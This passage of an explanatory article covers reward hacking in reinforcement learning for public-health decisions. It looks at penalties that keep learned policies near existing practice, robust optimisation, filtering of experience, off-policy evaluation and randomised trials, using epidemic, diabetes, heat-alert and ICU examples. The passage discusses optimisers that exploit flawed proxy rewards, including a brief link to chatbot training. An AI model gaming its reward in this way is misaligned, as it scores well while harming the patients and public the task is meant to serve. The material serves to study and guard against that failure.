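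Developers who train chatbots on human ratings already penalise departures from a trusted model, but the penalty usually compares only the choice of action in each situation. Small changes in action can add up over a long sequence of decisions. Giving slightly less insulin every five minutes barely changes the pattern of doses, yet the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the situations reached increases with this drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in the true reward. This may also be why detectors based on actions did so poorly.

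The base policy was trained to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used for the epidemic, and a standard insulin controller for diabetes. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Figures closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
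| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations only | −10.68 | −54.7 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the learned policies did far worse than the base policies. The penalty on actions prevented this but gave no improvement. The penalties that include situations prevented it and also improved on the base policies. The available improvement is the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. The best χ² penalty captured about 86% of this gap for diabetes but only 16% for the epidemic. A version that measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead reached −10.24 in the epidemic, or 21% of the gap.

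A result of 16% with no disaster is good for an agency that mainly wants to avoid doing harm, but poor for a government whose existing epidemic policy is causing many deaths.

Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is a sensible way to test the penalty, but it means these experiments do not show how common reward hacking is.

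The diabetes results also depend heavily on what researchers choose as the true reward. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped them, so a policy that saves money on insulin while the patient gets sicker is reward hacking, which matches most people's intuitions better. The same policy, tested on the same patient in the same simulator, could therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

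### How strong should the penalty be?

The table shows results for the penalty strength, out of several tested, that gave the highest true reward. A health agency could not choose the penalty strength this way. If it could measure the true reward well enough to tune the penalty, it could train on that reward instead.

The epidemic score depends heavily on the penalty's strength. With the χ² penalty on situations and actions, the score was −27.16 at a strength of 0.0008, the worst setting, and −11.17 at 0.0016, the best. Stronger penalties brought the score back to roughly that of the base policy. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty on situations, the score was −58.08 at a strength of 0.006, worse than with no penalty, and −10.60 at 0.012.

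In principle, the formula determines λ, but it requires r, the proxy's correlation with the unseen true reward. The proxy's standard deviation in the epidemic was 0.08, so the formula would give the best setting of 0.0016 only if r were above 0.999. If r were 0.7, it would give about 0.057, and at the nearest strengths tested this version did no better than the base policy, give or take 0.1.

When only situations were penalised, the results depended less on the penalty's strength. Over a twentyfold range of strengths, from 0.004 to 0.08, the median epidemic score stayed between −10.99 and −10.68, although the spread at one strength suggests that at least one run went badly. An agency that cannot tune the penalty should prefer a method whose results vary this little, even if another method scores slightly better at its best setting.

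A stronger penalty is not always safer. In theory, a very strong penalty returns the base policy, but in the diabetes simulator the strongest χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. Presumably the training process, which estimates the penalty as it goes, does not work well with one that large.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticise the use of the true reward for tuning as infeasible in practice. Their method considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This gives a tighter guarantee:

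true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

In the invented example, the smallest possible gain from moving weeks to strict restrictions rises from −0.57 to −0.48. The new policy could still do worse than the old one, but the possible harm is smaller.

In the epidemic and diabetes simulators, the new policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst case is expected because the method trains for it. A more informative test sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. In the epidemic simulator, the new policies generally had higher and steadier average rewards than the earlier ones, and the base policy did worst.

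The method still needs a value of r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result (r = 0.7 for the epidemic and r = 0.9 for diabetes). They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. An agency could roughly estimate r by carefully measuring the true objective for a sample of people under current practice. For heat alerts, that might mean visiting a few hundred older people during several heat waves and comparing the number who were ill with the number who went to hospital.

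A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known ingredients with unknown weights. It reports the weights under which the policy would perform worst, which helps officials see where their reward is fragile. But its advantage shrank when the true reward included an ingredient that was not on the list. In the epidemic, that ingredient was political cost, which the proxy had also left out. This version is therefore better suited to an agency that disagrees about the weights than to one that may have left out an ingredient.

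### Doing without a trusted policy

A different approach filters the experiences the algorithm learns from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) argue that staying close to a safe reference creates a trade-off between preventing reward hacking and achieving real improvement. Their algorithm first learns to estimate returns from a set of experiences that contain no reward hacking. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm forecasts what would happen if it learned from that experience and if it didn't. It keeps the experience only if, by its current estimates, learning from it would produce a policy at least as good as the one it would have otherwise.

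In four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots, the method performed almost as well as an algorithm trained on the true reward. The researchers have not tested it on a public-health problem, where suitable initial data would be hard to supply. If heat alerts have always led more ill people to seek care, that distortion is present even in hospital records that no optimiser had exploited, from before an agency used any algorithm. The algorithm would then learn that extra admissions on alert days are simply bad, and its forecasts would not correct this mistake.

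### What a restrained policy inherits

Staying close to existing practice preserves its mistakes as well as its strengths. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a near-optimal base policy leads to a near-optimal learned one if the penalised proxy return does not fall, but they give no such assurance when the base policy is bad. They also construct cases in which some policy would improve both the proxy and the true reward, yet the guaranteed improvement in true reward is never above zero. An algorithm that maximises this guarantee would then gain nothing by leaving the base policy.

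The care-management programme for Medicaid patients illustrates how strongly the penalty can restrict an algorithm. The programme's algorithm would have raised support for substance use from under 0.1% of actions to 26%. This change alone adds at least 0.259² / 0.001, or about 67, to χ². With r at 0.9, the proxy would have to improve by more than 3.5 standard deviations before the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* implied any benefit. A restrained algorithm would almost certainly have recommended far less of this support.

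That would be wise if the recommendation came from the prediction model's extrapolation, but a mistake if staff had been overlooking addiction for years. The penalty can't be used to tell which is true, because it measures how unusual an action is, not whether it works. The programme would have to offer the support to more patients and record what happened, which would also make the action less unusual and reduce the penalty.

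Keeping the optimiser close to existing practice is least attractive where that practice is unfair. If the hospitals that selected patients by predicted cost had used their old selections as the base policy, a penalty for departing from them would have made the racial bias slower to correct.

Heat alerts raise a milder form of the problem. If forecasters seldom issue alerts on the early-summer days when the fitted reward model estimates large benefits, a strong penalty would discourage the algorithm from recommending alerts on those days, even though this is one of its more promising options. That restraint would be useful if the estimated benefits were an error in the reward model, but the heat-alert data are too weak to determine whether the benefits are more likely to be real or an error.

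### Exploitation or failure to learn?

All of these methods assume an optimiser good enough to find the flaws in its reward. Present public-health systems often fail to optimise even the reward they are given. In the heat-alert study, learners that could issue alerts on any day did worse than the Weather Service on the modelled admissions they had been trained to reduce. They had failed to learn, because an algorithm that exploits its proxy scores well on it. The epidemic network probably failed in the same way when it raised and lowered vaccination along with closures, even though vaccination carried no economic penalty.

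For now, then, an algorithm is more likely to fail to learn than to exploit a flawed reward, at least where each decision has a faint effect and the algorithm has few options. The risk of exploitation grows when the algorithm has more options, when it can train indefinitely in a simulator with a crude reward, or when a more capable algorithm replaces an old one and nobody revisits the reward.

Simple restrictions can help with both faults. The best heat-alert learner beat the Weather Service's record only when limited to hot days. This rule also prevents an algorithm from wasting alerts on cool days, when the reward model wrongly predicts a small benefit. The researchers still had to tune the heat threshold, but an official can understand a threshold far more easily than a value of λ.

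An agency would notice a failure to learn more easily than exploitation of the proxy. An algorithm that has failed to learn usually has a poor proxy score, as the unrestricted heat-alert learners did. Successful exploitation produces a good score, just as a real improvement in health does. Because few programmes measure anything beyond the proxy, exploitation may be more common than the published record suggests.

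## How to test a reward before relying on its policy

An agency needs more evidence than a policy's score before relying on it. Zhao arranges this evidence in a six-rung ladder. Researchers first show that the decision problem makes clinical sense and that past records can support a fair comparison. They then estimate how well the policy would do, look for plausible changes that would make it fail, test it in practice, and keep monitoring it after launch. Zhao finds that most healthcare studies stop on the lower rungs, and objects when researchers describe a high score on past records as an improvement in care.

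### Changing the reward slightly

The easiest test is to change the reward slightly, train again and compare the policies. Zhao recommends reporting this comparison among a study's main results. If small changes lead to qualitatively different policies, Zhao argues, the reward has a specification problem and the comparison should not be used to pick a best policy.

*Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) examines how severe a patient's condition should be before a hospital moves them to intensive care as a precaution. In one version of the problem, raising one reward parameter from 240 to 260 moved the best threshold from 8 to 4. The simulated results for each threshold stayed stable, so the parameter mattered because it determined which threshold the hospital would use.

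When a small change in a weight abruptly switches the preferred policy, the old and new policies may both score well under the reward. In the earlier epidemic example, policy B overtakes policy A when the weight on contact rises from 26 to 27 admissions per unit. At 27, A scores 2,080 and B scores 2,075, which are nearly equal even though the policies differ by 400 admissions. Nobody can justify a weight to within one admission per unit, so officials should compare the two outcomes directly.

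It therefore helps to check how each policy scores under the other rewards, as well as whether the policy changes. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) did this for COVID-19 patients on ventilators in Dutch hospitals. Their algorithms chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The reward had an intermediate part, based on how well the lungs exchanged gases, and a final part, based on survival, length of stay and where the patient went afterwards. Nobody knew the right balance between the two, so the researchers trained models with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

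Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, one of which could change the settings only a step at a time. Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under the reward used to train them. The researchers then scored those policies under the other five reward weightings, and 44% failed. An agency that had tested each policy only on the reward used to train it would have missed these failures.

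Some of the failures may have little to do with the reward. Roggeveen and colleagues name overfitting as a possible cause. They kept about 335 of 1,118 admissions (30%) for testing, and choosing the best of 138,240 policies on so few patients will select some that scored well by chance. Passing the tests did not guarantee a sound policy either. One model's policies passed both rounds with high scores, but the model was biased against a particular combination of pressure and oxygen, which the researchers found only by inspecting its decisions.

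Retraining an algorithm with the same reward can also produce a different policy by chance. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained algorithms to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Long-term rewards, based on survival and the patient's condition at the end of the stay, led to more frequent high doses of fluid than a reward based on hourly changes in the predicted risk of death. With one weighting, the algorithm recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. But repeated runs with the same reward and different random starting values also produced noticeably different policies, though their estimated quality was similar. The policies varied more between runs with the long-term rewards. A researcher who trains only once with each reward cannot tell which differences come from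 the reward, so each reward needs several runs.

For heat alerts, the most useful change would be to remove the reward model's restriction that an alert cannot increase estimated admissions. If the learned policy then stopped issuing alerts early in the summer, that would show that the early alerts depended on the restriction. Researchers could also put heat stroke back into the count, or let alert fatigue last longer than 14 days.

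A policy that holds up under all these changes may still be wrong if every version of the reward has the same flaw. Roggeveen and colleagues lacked data on patients' lives after discharge, so they used time in intensive care as a stand-in for quality of life. All six weightings included it, so comparing them could not show whether it was a good stand-in.

### Scoring the policy on other outcomes

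An agency can look for a shared fault by measuring something the reward leaves out. If a heat-alert policy was trained on older people's hospital admissions, the agency could measure deaths, emergency visits, illness among people under 65, and burdens such as lost wages or the cost of opening cooling centres.

The San Diego study of emergency visits shows how this could work for existing alerts. Luque-García and colleagues estimated that heat advisories were associated with 346 extra visits over the study period and the more serious warnings with 76, together about 0.1% of the visits they analysed.

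Those extra visits could come from alerts persuading people with heat exhaustion to get treatment early, in which case deaths or severe cases should fall. If the alert policy is instead missing the most dangerous days, deaths could rise along with visits. The agency should therefore choose a set of outcomes in advance and write down which combinations would count against the policy, because otherwise it will be tempted to attribute any rise in visits to people seeking care earlier.

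It helps to choose outcomes whose faults differ from the reward's. Counting admissions at another hospital would repeat the care-seeking problem, whereas a death at home enters the death records even if nobody called an ambulance. But alerts affect deaths so little that a policy could do some harm without producing a detectable increase.

### Why a simulator cannot check its own reward

All these outcomes describe what happened under the old policy. To learn about a new one without using it, researchers often turn to a simulator. If the simulator takes its rewards from the model that trained the policy, its verdict has two parts:

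simulated gain = true gain + gain from the model's errors

Suppose, using invented figures, that an alert prevents 0.1 admissions in June and 0.2 in August, but the reward model puts the June figure at 0.3. If an algorithm moves five alerts from August to June, the simulator will show 0.5 fewer admissions, while the county would actually have 0.5 more. Simulating more summers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

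An optimiser searches for high scores, so it favours decisions that the model overrates, and the errors do not cancel out. In the heat-alert study, Considine and colleagues' test has this weakness because they scored the held-out summers with the same reward model they used for training. They drew 1,000 sets of coefficients, but the weakness remained because every set was for the same equations.

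*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how far such a model can be from reality. In its sepsis data, the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted by 5% for each four-hour step. With 21% of patients dying and an average stay of 13 steps, the doctors' policy was worth about 30. Saving every patient would have raised that to about 51. The model's estimates for the learned policy were as high as 70, which would require both no deaths and much shorter stays.

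A better check is to have a second team fit another reward model, using different records and different assumptions, and score the finished policy with it. Different records alone would remove only the chance errors. If both teams wrongly assumed that alerts never cause admissions, both models would contain the same error, and their scores could agree even though both were wrong.

### Reweighting past records

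Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data gathered under an old one. The basic method, importance sampling, needs no model of how patients respond. It gives more weight to past episodes that the new policy would have made more likely:

estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = Π [ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) ]

N is the number of episodes and Rₙ is the return in episode n. The weight wₙ is the product, over all decisions in that episode, of the recorded action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

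In this invented example, each episode has two hot days. The old policy had a 50% chance of issuing an alert on each day. The new policy would have an 80% chance on the first day and a 20% chance on the second. There is one past record of each pattern of alerts.

| Alerts issued | Chance, old policy | Chance, new policy | Weight | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day only | 25% | 64% | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 10 |
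| Both days | 25% | 16% | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 9 |
| Neither day | 25% | 16% | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 14 |
| Second day only | 25% | 4% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 12 |

The plain average is 11.25 admissions. The weighted estimate for the new policy is (25.6 + 5.76 + 8.96 + 1.92) / 4 = 10.56. One record contributes more than half of that total, so an unusual episode there would distort the estimate. A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 16 / 7.4, or about 2.2, so the four records give roughly the precision of 2.2 equally weighted ones.

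The loss compounds with every decision. In the example, the average squared ratio is 1.36 for one day and 1.36², or 1.85, for two. Even if the new policy differed only slightly, issuing an alert with 60% probability each day instead of 50%, the daily average would be 1.04. Over a 152-day summer, 1.04¹⁵² is about 390, so an analyst would need about 390 recorded summers to learn as much as from one summer under the new policy.

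Real heat alerts are a less extreme case, because on most days neither policy would issue one and the ratio stays close to 1. The hottest tenth of a county's days comes to about 15 days a summer, and the Weather Service issued alerts on about 26% of them. If a new policy issued alerts on half of those 15 days and otherwise matched the old one, about 51 recorded summers would be as informative as one summer under the new policy. The heat-alert study has eleven summers for each of 761 counties. Pooling them gives 8,371 county-summers, equivalent to about 165 under the new policy, which is far too few to detect a 0.03% change in admissions.

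A policy that always takes the same action in a given situation makes this problem worse, since one mismatch reduces an episode's weight to zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment their learned policy recommended. Those patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. With one of the estimators, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs, but the only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had considered well enough to go without them.

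Heat alerts have the same problem in reverse, because forecasters issue them on dangerous days. Importance sampling corrects for this only if the records contain everything that influenced both the forecaster's decision and people's health. An analyst would also have to estimate the probability of each alert, because nobody recorded it.

The choice of reward affects how well this test works. Riachi and colleagues note that a reward based only on survival is simpler and less prone to mis-specification than one with intermediate scores, but it makes off-policy estimates more variable. With daily admissions as the reward, an analyst can weight each day by the alerts of the previous two weeks instead of the whole summer, if an alert's effects end within that time, as the heat-alert model assumes. That would keep far more of the data, but alert fatigue that lasted longer would bias the result.

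Doubly robust methods combine the weights with a model of outcomes, which usually reduces the variance but can bring back some of the model's errors. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, used such a method and then translated the estimated values into mortality and laboratory results, using data from patients treated under the clinicians' own policy, whose outcomes were known. This makes the estimated values easier to interpret, but their relationship with mortality may not hold under a different policy.

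If the records include deaths or emergency visits, off-policy evaluation can estimate them under a policy as easily as it estimates the original reward. But it cannot show which of those outcomes the agency should have rewarded, so even a perfect estimate of a faulty reward measures the wrong quantity.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which policy or action applies, so how dangerous each day was cannot explain the difference in outcomes. An agency could randomly assign whole areas to the old or new policy for a summer, or keep its usual rules on clearly dangerous and clearly safe days and randomise only the borderline ones. In either case, it should publish beforehand which outcomes it will measure and how it will analyse them. Before the randomised trial, a silent trial, in which staff see the policy's recommendations but don't act on them, can catch faults in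 the data feed.

The difficulty is size. Suppose two equal groups would each have M admissions under the old policy, and the new policy prevents a fraction δ of them in one group. The expected difference is Mδ. If admissions vary only by chance, its standard error is about √(2M). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

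M ≈ 15.7 / δ²

The table applies this to effects from the heat-alert study and to the largest effect that seemed consistent with a comparison of matched days in the Medicare records.

| What the trial compares | Assumed reduction, δ | Admissions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned policy with the Weather Service's record | 0.03% | About 170 million |
| Alerts with no alerts, over a summer | 1.4% | About 80,000 |
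| An alert with no alert on the same day, upper limit from matched days | 3% | About 17,000 |
| An alert with no alert, as the reward model implies | 16% | About 600 |

Medicare enrollees have roughly 725,000 of these admissions each summer, so a trial comparing the learned policy with existing practice would take more than 450 years even if it included every enrollee. Comparing alerts with no alerts needs far fewer people, but no agency should leave a county without warnings all summer. Counties also differ for reasons unrelated to alerts. If those differences amounted to 5% of admissions, the trial would need about 200 counties in each group even before allowing for chance variation.

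Randomising borderline days is the most promising design. It would test the effect of one alert, which is the part of the reward model most in doubt, rather than the difference between two similar policies. If an alert really prevents 16% of a day's admissions, a trial in counties with 10,000 enrollees, which have about one such admission a day, would need about 600 borderline days with an alert and 600 without to detect the effect. Detecting a 3% effect would take about 35,000 days in all, perhaps two or three summers if borderline days were as common across the country as alert days are now. These are minimum figures, because real admissions vary more than they would by chance alone.

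The trial would need to follow people for several days after each decision, because an alert may delay an admission or weaken the response to the next alert. Neighbouring counties often share television stations, so the agency should randomise them together. It could then fit the reward model to the trial's results and retrain the policy. Randomising a small share of borderline days every summer would keep the estimates current and provide the known probabilities that importance sampling requires.

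Researchers have already run trials of learned policies where the action is a phone call or a message. ARMMAN's randomised study of maternal health calls collected data on supplements and birth weight, but its evidence of better health was weak. Zhao finds that mobile health studies include randomisation more often than other work in the field, but their outcome is often short-term behaviour. A trial that uses the algorithm's own reward as its main outcome can show that the algorithm works as designed, but not whether the reward was well chosen.

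### Which disputes a test can settle

| Dispute | Most useful test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the heat-alert policy favour early summer only because its model rules out harm? | Remove that restriction and train again | Whether early alerts really help |
| Does a policy trained on older people's admissions neglect building workers? | Score it on heat illness among people of working age | Whether extra visits reflect more illness or more care-seeking |
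| Would a policy close to current practice have done better in past years? | Reweight past records | The influence of anything the records omit |
| Do alerts themselves raise admissions for dehydration, or is it the heat? | Randomise borderline alerts | Whether the extra patients benefited from going to hospital |
| How many admissions would justify closing schools for a month? | None | The whole question |

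A trial could measure the admissions a closure prevents, the lessons children miss and the wages their parents lose, and a survey could estimate what people would pay to avoid each. Neither would establish how much health a government should give up for a given amount of liberty or income, or whether a poor family's lost wages should count for more than a rich family's. Where such a trade-off is contested, Zhao recommends publishing a Pareto front, or the results for each group, instead of a single weighted score.
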